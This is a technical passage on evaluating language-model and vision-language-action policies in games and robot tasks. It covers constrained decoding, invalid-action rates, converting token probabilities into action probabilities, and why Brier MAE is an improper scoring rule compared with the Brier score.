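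In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call $\alpha$ the feasible mass and measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence equals $\log(1/\alpha)$. With natural logarithms, it is 0.01 when the feasible mass is 99% and 3.9 when it is 2%. For an output of several tokens, the distortions add up.

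The new probabilities may be overconfident, depending on which outputs held the discarded probability. In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) studied models that had to choose a label for a text, such as an emotion. Restricting the choice to the permitted labels discards the probability the model gave to their near-synonyms, which may support a label other than the one chosen. When the researchers added that probability to the labels closest in meaning, one small model's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.57 to about 0.07, and its accuracy measures improved slightly.

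*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. There, dividing by the total probability of the permitted labels improved calibration, because the raw probabilities mostly reflected how well the model had understood the task format. The two findings are compatible. Renormalised probabilities can be better than raw ones and still worse than probabilities that take synonyms into account. Both studies concern text labels, so neither settles what happens with game moves or robot commands. An evaluator who reports the feasible mass beside the masked probabilities at least lets readers see how much the mask removed. (How to score the probability outside the legal set is a separate question, which belongs with the calculation of action probabilities.)

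### Grammar constraints

A grammar is a set of formal rules that defines which strings are acceptable. At each step, grammar-constrained decoding masks the tokens that cannot lead to an acceptable string. A simple grammar for chess moves would rule out "I would bring out a knight" but allow e2e5, which is illegal in the starting position. To exclude illegal moves too, the program would need a new grammar for each position.

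A constraint that works token by token can also change the relative probabilities of legal actions. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin its move with K, for a king move, or with e, for a pawn move. After K, 10% of its probability goes to legal moves, compared with 90% after e. Without the constraint, if the evaluator discarded the illegal moves, 10% of the remaining moves would be king moves. The constraint allows both first tokens, because each can lead to a legal move, and then forces a legal ending, so king moves make up 50%.

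*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a smaller example. A model writes three binary digits at random, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3, but token-by-token masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The distortion is much larger in an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), where a string that should have probability 1/17 gets 1/2. The correct probabilities depend on everything the model might write after each token, and *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that computing them exactly is generally impractical. It instead trains the model with the constraint switched on.

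Retries without feedback do not have this problem. If every attempt is a fresh sample, rejecting the invalid ones leaves the relative probabilities of the legal actions unchanged. However, retrying takes extra computation, which becomes prohibitive when the model gives legal actions little total probability.

Reddy and colleagues show that a constraint can change answers as well as probabilities. They required models to answer maths questions in a fixed data format. When asked to find $x$ in $3(2x-1)=81$, the constrained model answered 27, the value of $2x-1$. When it wrote a free draft before filling in the format, it correctly answered 14. On a set of school maths problems, drafting first raised a small model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. Some of that gain may come from the extra room to reason rather than from less distortion, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Either way,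 the result supports letting a policy reason freely first and constraining only its final action.

### Code that checks the moves

A harness is the program that connects a model to its task. It can include code that checks each action before the game receives it. People usually write this code by hand for each game. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write it instead. They chose Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small model that had done badly in a Game Arena chess competition, where illegal moves accounted for 78% of its losses.

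For each game, Gemini wrote one function that proposes a legal action and another that judges whether an action is legal. The researchers ran the code in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps, and stopped when the code crashed or made an illegal move. Gemini then revised the code using a sample of the failures. They repeated this until every action was legal or time ran out, which took 14.5 rounds on average. When the finished system plays, Gemini proposes a move and the code checks it. If the code rejects the move, Gemini gets a warning and tries again.

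The test covered 145 text games for one or two players, including chess, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Lou and colleagues left out nine games with free-form dialogue and removed lists of available moves from the game text. They ran the finished code on new episodes of 1,000 steps, with ten random seeds per game, and every action was legal.

They tested actual play in only 32 of the games, and there the harness was less complete in preventing illegal moves. They list the share of legal actions for the 16 one-player games, and in seven of these the system with the harness still made some illegal moves.

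| Game | Legal actions, Gemini alone | Legal actions, with harness |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 67.97% | 98.25% |
| Rush Hour | 82.17% | 97.24% |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.70% | 96.59% |
| Minesweeper | 88.69% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 91.89% | 98.48% |

This may be because Gemini's own moves led to positions, or took forms, that the code's tests had not covered. The share of legal actions also can't reveal the opposite error, in which the code rejects a good legal move.

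The harness improved play. In two-player games, Gemini-2.5-Flash with the harness won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2%. In one-player games, the harness raised its average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for the larger model. Results for individual games are noisy because each is based on 20 matches. In Bandit, where nearly all actions were legal with or without the harness, the reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208.

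### Reporting both rates

One reasonable objection to counting invalid outputs before repair is that evaluators should score the whole system with its safeguards on. Users only ever deal with the whole system, and nobody deploys a bare model if a few lines of code would stop its illegal moves. Lou and colleagues also note that an "agent" often means a model together with its harness.

That is the right score for someone choosing a system for a task the safeguards already cover. It is a poor guide to a new task, where the clamp may have the wrong range or the checking code may not exist yet. It also leaves out the repairs themselves, such as extra attempts and default moves. A policy whose output is clamped at every step scores zero, the same as one whose output never has to be clamped.

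An evaluator should therefore report the invalid-action rate both before and after repair, and name the repair. What to count before repair depends on the method:

- With retries or checking code, count first attempts only. In the clustered example above, 20% of first attempts are invalid, but 33% of all attempts are, because the hard positions generate most of the retries.
- With clamping, count the outputs that the clamp had to move.
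- With masking, average $1-\alpha$ over all steps. If each action is a single choice, this is the invalid-action rate to expect from sampling without the mask. For actions that take several tokens, a separate run without the constraint is simpler.

The rate after repair should be the share of turns that still end without a legal action from the model. This includes turns that end in a default action, even though the game accepts it. For the policy with a 20% rate and three retries, we would report 20% before repair. The rate after repair would be 0.16% if the attempts were independent and 7.2% if the failures were clustered as in the example, and only measurement can show which it is.

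## Turning token probabilities into action probabilities

An evaluator can count invalid outputs without knowing anything about a policy's confidence. Brier-type error and calibration require a probability for each action, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. If the evaluator can read the logits, one rule covers the conversion: the probability of an action is the total probability of all outputs that the evaluator's program would read as that action. With $y$ for a possible output and $s$ for the observation and instruction,

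$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_{y\,:\,\mathrm{parse}(y)=a}P(y\mid s)$$

The sum is easy to compute when each output is one token, harder when actions take several tokens, and impossible to compute exactly when the model reasons before acting.

### OpenVLA and Pi0 FAST

Because OpenVLA was limited to one token per step, Guruprasad and colleagues could use a fixed table that mapped tokens to game actions. They built the table by unnormalising (rescaling) each token's value from the −1 to 1 scale and rounding the result. At each game step, they applied softmax to the logits from Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, and used the table to add up the probabilities of the tokens mapped to each action.

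If the scale maps exactly onto Heist's actions 0 to 8, a token with value $x$ becomes $4(x+1)$ before rounding. Suppose five tokens share all the probability:

| Token's value | Unnormalised | Game action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 6 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 6.8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 7.0 | 7 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 7.2 | 7 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 7.6 | 8 | 30% |

Action 7 (right) has a total probability of 60%, but the most probable single token belongs to action 8 (right and up), which has a total probability of only 30%. A policy that always outputs its top token would therefore choose action 8, and the exact match rate would score that action even though action 7 is more probable. An evaluator should state which action counts as the policy's choice and use that action's probability as its confidence.

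The mapping also affects the probabilities, because rounding gives actions 0 and 8 half as much of the scale as the others. A policy that spread its probability evenly over the scale would therefore give 12.5% to each of the seven middle actions and 6.25% to each of the two at the ends. Guruprasad and colleagues found that OpenVLA rarely reproduced the expert's actions near the ends of the range, with recall as low as 3%. The smaller shares can explain only part of this, because recall was also low for action 1, which has a full-sized share.

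Pi0 FAST needed more adaptation. It normally compresses a whole sequence of movements by describing it as a mix of slow and fast waves, then merging common patterns into tokens. To get a single game action, Guruprasad and colleagues had it output one time step and one dimension. They also limited decoding to four tokens: the word "Action", a colon, a space and a location token from PaliGemma, the VLM inside Pi0 FAST. Only the location token represents the action, so they mapped location tokens to game actions and grouped the probabilities as they had for OpenVLA.

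The grouped probabilities are conditional on the first three tokens. If a model has a 90% probability of writing those tokens and then assigns 50% to "right", the complete output has a probability of 45%. An evaluator who reports only the 50% leaves out the chance of a format error.

### Actions that take several tokens

A tool call such as `open_lock(red)` takes several tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

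$$P(y\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid s,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The evaluator can calculate the probability of an action the model did not choose. In a method called teacher forcing, the evaluator appends the action to the prompt and reads the probability the model gives to each of the action's tokens.

An action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so longer actions tend to get lower probabilities. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, where they trained a model to choose among combinations of four genomics tools. The 16 combinations were 5 to 13 tokens long, and the shortest used no tools, so the raw probabilities favoured doing nothing. To correct for length, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of each combination's tokens and applied softmax to the 16 averages. *True Knowledge Comes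 from Practice* (2024) had earlier proposed averaging over tokens for language models that act in simulated environments, but it recommended averaging over words because averaging over tokens slightly overcorrects for length.

Averaging changes what the numbers mean. Suppose a model can write `wait` as one token and `open_lock(red)` as four:

| | `wait` | `open_lock(red)` |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
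| Product | 40% | 31% |
| Length-normalised score | 40% | 74% |
| Score rescaled to total 100% | 35% | 65% |

The length-normalised scores add up to 114%, so they can't be probabilities, as *MARS* (2024) points out about such scores in general. Rescaling them to add up to 100% still puts `open_lock(red)` well ahead, even though a model that samples its tokens would write `wait` more often. The product is therefore the right choice for judging the raw policy. Length-normalised scores are useful for choosing from a fixed list of actions, which is a different way of running the policy. When Liu, Ma and colleagues picked the highest-scoring combination instead of letting the model write freely, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on how they trained the model.

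The simplest solution is to give every action a one-token label, such as a digit. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, makes no length correction on a test whose only answers are "yes" and "no", because each answer is a single token.

### Several wordings of one action

A model may write the same move as "7", "right" or "Right". If the parser accepts all three, the evaluator should add up their probabilities. If the model gives 30% to "7", 25% to "right" and 10% to "Right", the move has a probability of 65%.

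A tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) may treat "7" with and without a space in front as different tokens. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) had a similar problem in *The Cost of Reasoning* when locating the tags around a model's answer, so they searched for six versions of each tag, with no prefix or with different kinds of space or line break in front.

An evaluator can't list every way of wording an action in free text, so the total probability of the known wordings is a lower bound on the action's probability. The remaining probability shouldn't automatically count as invalid.

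### Robot commands

When OpenVLA controls a robot arm, it outputs seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement, including the gripper. If each chosen token has a probability of 90%, the average is 90%, but the probability of the whole command is the product of the seven, about 48%. Evaluators need the product if they compare complete commands with an expert's, but can use the seven probabilities as they are if they compare each dimension separately.

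Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used token probabilities to predict whether a robot would complete its task. They tested four VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. For each trial, they combined the probabilities of the tokens in the first command into one confidence value. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of trials with similar confidence.

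| How the token probabilities are combined | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.170 | 0.116 | 0.123 | 0.140 |
| Geometric mean | 0.160 | 0.113 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Lowest | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.336 | 0.442 |
| Highest | 0.251 | 0.147 | 0.049 | 0.148 |

The arithmetic mean has the lowest error on average, and Zollo and Zemel use it as their default, but no method is best for every model.

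When the highest token probability is used, the error almost equals each model's failure rate, which was about 25% for OpenVLA, 15% for MolmoAct and NORA, and 4% for UniVLA. This would happen if at least one token nearly always had a probability close to 100%, because the method would then report near-certainty on every trial. Such a forecast is good only for a robot that almost never fails, which would explain the low error for UniVLA.

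MolmoAct uses several tokens for each dimension, so Zollo and Zemel averaged within each dimension before averaging across dimensions. UniVLA and NORA have no probabilities for single dimensions. UniVLA outputs four latent tokens (codes whose meaning the model learned in training), each chosen from 16 possibilities, and a decoder turns all four together into a movement. NORA's tokens encode a series of movements, and each token can mix information from all dimensions.

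For these two models, a token's probability is not the probability of a particular movement. Different codes may decode to nearly the same movement, so a model could give each code a low probability even when their combined probability is high. UniVLA's four tokens allow 65,536 combinations. In principle, an evaluator could decode them all and add up the probabilities of those that produce nearly the same movement, but doing this at every step would be slow. Zollo and Zemel averaged the token probabilities instead. They found that higher success went with lower calibration error in OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but less clearly in UniVLA and NORA, and they suggest that the indirect encoding may partly explain the difference.

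### Probability outside the legal set

The probabilities of all legal actions may sum to well below 1. Suppose a policy gives 0.15 to the expert's action, 0.05 to the other legal actions combined, and 0.80 to tokens that don't represent a legal action. Brier MAE, which the next section derives, sums the absolute differences between the probabilities and the actual outcome, and ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The score depends heavily on how the evaluator handles the 0.80.

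| Treatment of the invalid 0.80 | Expert's action | Other legal actions | Invalid | Brier MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 0.15 | 0.05 | Not scored | 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Renormalise the rest | 0.75 | 0.25 | Removed | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Count "invalid" as one more class | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 + 0.05 + 0.80 = 1.70 |

Dropping the invalid probability rewards a policy for producing invalid output. A policy that put all of its probability on invalid tokens would have a Brier MAE of 1.00, much better than the 1.78 of a uniform guess among Heist's nine actions.

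Renormalising gives the score of the policy with a mask, so it suits a finished system that will have one.

To judge the raw model, we recommend counting "invalid" as one more class. The probabilities then add up to 1, and a policy that puts all its probability on invalid tokens gets the worst possible score of 2. MultiNet's rule is similar but more abrupt, because it assigns a score of 2 to every invalid output. If the policy in the example produced an invalid output, MultiNet's rule would give it 2 instead of 1.70, with no credit for the 0.15 probability it put on the expert's action.

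However, the score combines format errors with bad choices. A policy that picks the right move but writes it in the wrong format can score as badly as one that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong move. Reporting the renormalised score as well separates the two problems. Here, a renormalised score of 0.50 beside the original 1.70 would indicate that the policy's main problem is producing a legal action, and that it chooses fairly well among the legal ones.

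### Models that reason before acting

Many models write out their reasoning before they give an action. The probability of the final action token then depends on the reasoning that came before it. The action's overall probability is an average over every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_r P(r\mid s)\,P(a\mid s,r)$$

A single run provides only one value of $P(a\mid s,r)$. Suppose a model plays the same Heist position ten times. In six runs it writes a plan to fetch the blue key and moves right, and in four it writes a plan to fetch the red key and moves up. The plan already determines the action, so the final token has a probability of 99% in every run, even though the model moves right only about 60% of the time.

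Teacher forcing doesn't solve this if the text includes the model's own reasoning. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, calculates the probability of an answer given the question and the reasoning, so its result is also conditional on one chain.

Welch and colleagues found the same pattern in VLMs that answer questions about images. They compared the probability of the answer tokens with agreement, the share of ten runs that gave the most common answer. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. The last two columns show how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

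| Version of the model | Accuracy | Answer-token probability | Agreement across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but its answer-token probabilities much less informative. In the version trained to reason, these probabilities were almost useless for spotting errors.

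Calibration changed in a similar way. Without reasoning, token probability had the lowest calibration error of three confidence measures in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. With reasoning, agreement had the lowest error in 13 of the 16.

To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 answers that the model had already mentioned in its reasoning, hid those mentions, and recalculated each answer's probability. The score for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that the probability is high largely because the reasoning has already stated the answer.

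*Back to Basics* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of token positions substantially influence the path of the reasoning, and that the top token at the other positions often has a probability above 0.9. If the model settles on an action at one of the influential positions, the probability of the action token at the end may reveal little about how uncertain that choice was.

Agreement also has limits, since a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. On a test of recognising pet breeds, reasoning slightly lowered accuracy and also made agreement less informative, with the score falling from 0.525 to 0.264. The experiments used question answering with models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models or for game moves.

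An evaluator who can read the logits can combine the two kinds of information by having the policy reason about the same observation several times and averaging the action probabilities from the ends of the runs. In the Heist example, this gives about 60% for right and 40% for up. The runs have to use random sampling, because otherwise the model would normally repeat the same reasoning and appear certain. If only one run per step is possible, the evaluator should report the result as confidence given that reasoning, not as the probability of the action.

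### Settings that change the probabilities

**Temperature** is a number that divides every logit before softmax. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and raises the probability of right from 67% to 87%. Changing the temperature adds no information to the model's output, but it can greatly change the model's measured calibration.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while top-p adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a limit. In the same example, a top-p limit of 90% removes down, which had a probability of 9%, and leaves right at 73% and up at 27%. If the expert moved down, Brier MAE would rise from 1.82 to the maximum of 2. Welch and colleagues used each model's recommended settings, with temperatures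 from 0.7 to 1.0 and top-p limits from 80% to 100%.

The software may report probabilities from before or after these changes. By default, vLLM, a program for running language models, calculates log-probabilities before applying temperature or truncation, according to the vLLM forum discussion *How to get probs directly*. Its `processed_logprobs` setting returns them afterwards. Log-probabilities from before these changes are better for comparing models because they leave out differences in sampling settings, while those from afterwards describe the policy actually used to choose actions. An evaluator should report which kind was used and the sampling settings.

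Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, can also change the logits. Guruprasad and colleagues used none. Zollo and Zemel tested OpenVLA at full precision and in two quantised versions, with 500 trials for each result:

| LIBERO task set | Success: full, 8-bit, 4-bit | Calibration error: full, 8-bit, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8%, 84.4%, 82.2% | 0.088, 0.070, 0.067 |
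| Object | 88.0%, 87.6%, 85.0% | 0.060, 0.057, 0.091 |
| Goal | 75.8%, 76.0%, 71.2% | 0.151, 0.140, 0.161 |

The 8-bit version did about as well as the original. The 4-bit version was somewhat worse on two of the three task sets, though differences of this size could be due to chance. These results don't show that quantisation is harmless for other models, so a report should still state the precision.

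Rewording the instruction can also change the model's output. Zollo and Zemel rephrased each instruction in 20 ways without changing its meaning and compared OpenVLA's first command for each version with its first command for the original. All six movement dimensions matched exactly in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the task set, although the gripper setting almost always matched. Most of the changes were small, with an average difference of at most 0.045 on the scale from −1 to 1, less than a fifth of the distance between neighbouring actions in the Heist mapping. But a small shift near a rounding boundary can change the game action, so an evaluator should publish the exact instruction with the scores.

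## Computing Brier-type error

Once an evaluator has a probability for every legal action, they write the expert's action as a list with a 1 for the action taken and a 0 for every other action. If the expert moves right in Heist, the list has a 1 at action 7 and eight zeros. A Brier-type error is the distance between this list and the policy's probabilities, so lower is better.

### The squared score and the absolute score

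Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, squared the differences. Let $f_i$ be the probability the policy gives to action $i$ at one step, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the expert took that action and 0 otherwise. The Brier score for the step is

$$\sum_i (f_i-o_i)^2$$

MultiNet's Brier MAE (mean absolute error) uses the size of each difference without squaring it:

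$$\sum_i |f_i-o_i|$$

The evaluator then averages either score over all the steps in the test.

Both are 0 for a policy that puts all its probability on the expert's action at every step, and 2 for a policy that always puts all of it on one wrong action.

Take the Heist reply from earlier, which gave 0.58 to right, 0.28 to up and 0.02 to each of the other seven actions. If the expert moved right, the differences are 0.42 for right, 0.28 for up and 0.02 for each of the rest. They add up to 0.84, and their squares add up to 0.26. The same reply scores much worse if the expert did something else:

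| Expert's action | Probability the policy gave it | Brier score | Brier MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Up | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.44 |
| Any one of the other seven | 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.96 |

Many papers use a simpler Brier score that scores only the confidence in the chosen output. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average of $(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. This version runs from 0 to 1. It gives 0.18 for the first row of the table, while the multi-class version gives 0.26, so researchers should report which version they used.

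### What Brier MAE depends on

Let $p$ be the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. The difference for that action is $1-p$. If the probabilities add up to 1, the other actions share the remaining $1-p$, and each of their differences is just their own probability. The total for one step is therefore

$$(1-p)+(1-p)=2(1-p)$$

Brier MAE depends only on the probability given to the expert's action. If a policy gives that action 2%, its Brier MAE for the step is 1.96 whether it puts the other 98% on one wrong action or divides it equally among eight. The Brier score is 1.92 in the first case and 1.08 in the second, because squaring penalises a large probability on one wrong action more than the same total spread over several.

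Averaged over all steps, Brier MAE is $2(1 - \bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the mean of $p$, the probability the policy gives the expert's action. A score of 1.20 means that the policy gave the expert's action a 40% probability on average. If a policy always puts all its probability on one action, $p$ is either 1 or 0, so Brier MAE is twice the error rate.

If a less certain policy samples its moves from its own probabilities, it matches the expert at a given step with probability $p$. Brier MAE is therefore twice the expected error rate from sampling, which makes it closer to a measure of accuracy than of calibration.

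### Proper scoring rules

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed. Weather forecasters of the time sometimes found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. The modern term for a score that prevents this is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. For an error, where lower is better, scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* gives the equivalent condition

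$$\mathbb{E}\,S(q,Y)\le \mathbb{E}\,S(f,Y)\quad\text{when } Y \text{ follows } q$$

Here $q$ is the true distribution, $f$ is any other forecast and $Y$ is the outcome.

The Brier score is strictly proper, but Brier MAE is not proper. Suppose the expert goes right 60% of the time and up 40% of the time in a certain kind of Heist position. The honest forecast is then 60% right and 40% up. The table gives the expected error of that forecast and three others, with the logarithmic score for comparison.

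| Probability given to right | Brier MAE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | Infinite |

The forecast that matches the true probabilities has the lowest Brier score. Brier MAE, however, falls as the forecast becomes more overconfident, and is lowest for a policy that assigns 100% probability to actions that are wrong 40% of the time.

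The reason is that the expected Brier MAE is a straight-line function of the forecast:

$$2\Big(1-\sum_i q_i f_i\Big)$$

Moving probability from a less likely action to a more likely one always lowers it, so the best strategy is to put everything on the most likely action. Statisticians have long known this about linear scores, a family in which Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, includes the mean absolute probability error. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, show that the simplest linear score, which rewards only the probability given to the actual outcome, favours forecasts with too much probability on likely outcomes and too little on unlikely ones. They repair it by adding the sum of the squared probabilities. The same repair turns Brier MAE into the Brier score. For a single step,

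$$\text{Brier score}=\text{Brier MAE}-\Big(1-\sum_i f_i^2\Big)$$

The term in brackets is zero for a policy that is certain and grows as the policy spreads its probability, so the Brier score rewards expressing uncertainty. In the 60/40 example, the honest forecast is 0.16 worse than the certain one on Brier MAE, but the term improves the honest forecast's Brier score by 0.48 and leaves the certain one's unchanged.

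Bröcker and Smith argue that the case for proper scores doesn't depend on the forecaster's motives. An improper score can rank another forecast above the one the outcomes actually follow, leading an evaluator to pick the wrong model. Proper scores therefore matter even for a language model, which has usually never seen the score and so can't exaggerate its forecasts to improve it.

People also use scores to tune models. Suppose the probabilities in the earlier three-action example, 67%, 24% and 9%, are perfectly calibrated. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the policy overconfident, but its expected Brier MAE improves from 0.98 to 0.79. At a temperature close to zero, it falls to 0.67. The Brier score gets worse at each step, from 0.49 to 0.55 to 0.67. A developer who chose the temperature by Brier MAE would therefore remove all the information about uncertainty from the policy's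 probabilities.

**The logarithmic score** is the main alternative to the Brier score. For each step it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is again the probability the model gives to the expert's action. It is strictly proper, and Lin and colleagues describe it as the standard score for whole sequences of text. Like Brier MAE, it ignores how the remaining probability is spread, so that feature alone doesn't make a score improper. Whether such a score is proper depends on the shape of its penalty, which for the logarithmic score rises ever more steeply as $p$ approaches zero.

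Bröcker and Smith point out that the logarithmic score is infinite if a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens. A policy can easily give an action zero probability, either by writing "0.0" beside it in a list or because top-p truncation removed it. One infinite score makes the average over a million steps infinite. An evaluator can replace zeros with a small number, but that number then determines the penalty for the worst steps, which is 6.9 for 0.001 and 9.2 for 0.0001. The Brier score avoids the problem because it can't exceed 2.

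The exact match rate is proper when the policy takes its most probable action. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) classify this kind of score as proper but not strictly proper. Exaggerating the top action's probability cannot raise the exact match rate, so in this respect it is a safer measure than Brier MAE. However, it also gives no reason to report the right probability.

### MultiNet's case for absolute error

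Guruprasad and colleagues use absolute rather than squared error because it keeps "the original scale of the data", which makes it easier to interpret, and because it is less sensitive to outliers. They also state that the measure shows how well calibrated a model's predictions are. *Do Multimodal Foundation Models Truly Generalize?* repeats both reasons and uses Brier MAE to "quantify calibration".

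The first reason is good because Brier MAE converts directly into the average probability the model gives the expert's action, which is easier to explain than a sum of squares.

The argument about outliers is weaker. It comes from problems such as predicting a robot's joint angles, where one very large error, once squared, can dominate the average. Probabilities can't be wrong by more than 1, so no step can contribute more than 2 to either score. Absolute error makes the worst steps stand out less. In Heist, the worst possible step scores 1.1 times as much as a uniform guess on Brier MAE, compared with 2.25 times on the Brier score. But in those steps the policy was sure of a wrong move, so an evaluator interested in calibration would want to see them.

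The claim about calibration is mistaken, because a policy's Brier MAE is not evidence of how well calibrated it is. In the 60/40 example, the calibrated policy has a higher Brier MAE (0.96) than the overconfident one (0.80). A uniform guess in Heist is also calibrated on average, yet its Brier MAE is 1.78.

The confusion can make an underconfident model look overconfident. For version 1.0, Guruprasad and colleagues write that a poor Brier score with a good exact match rate suggests that the model is overconfident. Suppose a policy takes its top action, matches the expert at 90% of steps and has a Brier MAE of 1.20. This error means that it gave the expert's action an average probability of only 40%. Even if it was completely certain at every step it got wrong, its average confidence in its chosen action can't be above 50%, which is far below its 90% accuracy, so it is underconfident.

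The Brier score, which squares the errors, also depends on how well the policy separates likely from unlikely actions, so it is not a pure measure of calibration either. The next section separates the two components. But misreporting a policy's probabilities can't improve its expected Brier score. Evaluators who want results comparable with MultiNet's can also report Brier MAE, which uses the same probabilities and takes almost no extra computation.

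### What an uninformed policy would score

A Brier-type error is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a uniform guess, which gives each of the $R$ actions a probability of $1/R$. Its Brier MAE is $2(1-1/R)$ and its Brier score is half that, whichever action the expert takes.

| Number of actions | Where it applies | Brier MAE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Heist in MultiNet | 1.78 | 0.89 |
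| 15 | Procgen's full set of buttons | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 36 | Pairs of actions in Overcooked | 1.94 | 0.97 |

On Brier MAE, all three baselines are close to the maximum of 2, so a score that looks poor may be better than guessing. A Brier MAE of 1.85 is worse than a uniform guess in Heist. In Overcooked, the same score means that the model gave the expert's pair of actions a probability of 7.5% on average, nearly three times what a uniform guess would give it. Scores from games with different numbers of actions therefore can't be ranked together without an adjustment.

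One adjustment is a skill score, which meteorologists use to compare places with different weather. When a perfect score is 0, the formula is

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{policy's score}}{\text{baseline's score}}$$

A Brier score of 0.40 in Heist gives a skill of 0.55. A uniform guess has a skill of 0, and a worse forecast has a negative skill. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The problem arises when the baseline's score depends on the outcomes, but a uniform guess gets the same score at every step, so dividing by it only changes the scale. The skill score still can't correct for one game being harder to predict than another, and Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations.

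A uniform guess is also a weak opponent if the expert uses some actions much more than others. Brier showed that the best forecast for someone who must repeat the same one every time is the frequency of each outcome. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, while the real forecasts scored 0.19. Suppose similarly that a Heist expert moves right at 30% of steps and uses the other eight actions equally often. Three policies that never look at the screen would then score as follows:

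| Forecast repeated at every step | Brier MAE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth for each action | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| The expert's frequencies | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| 100% for right | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Forecasting the frequencies gets the best Brier score, and false certainty gets the worst. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself", but Brier MAE gives that forecaster the best score.

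Guruprasad and colleagues found that all the models in MultiNet concentrated their outputs on a few actions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 most often chose to move right, the direction of progress in many Procgen games. This habit improves a model's Brier MAE wherever the expert favors the same actions. An evaluator should therefore compare a model's Brier MAE with the score for always predicting the expert's most common action, and its Brier score with the score for always predicting the expert's action frequencies.

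### Invalid outputs inside the average

Because MultiNet gives every invalid output a Brier MAE of 2, its average mixes invalid outputs with wrong choices. If $v$ is the share of outputs that are invalid and $B$ is the Brier MAE on the valid ones,

$$\text{total}=2v+(1-v)B$$

An evaluator who knows the total and the invalid-action rate can separate them:

$$B=\frac{\text{total}-2v}{1-v}$$

The same total can describe very different policies. Each row below has a total of 1.80.

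| Invalid outputs | Brier MAE on valid outputs | Mean probability of the expert's action on valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 10% |
| 40% | 1.67 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 100% |

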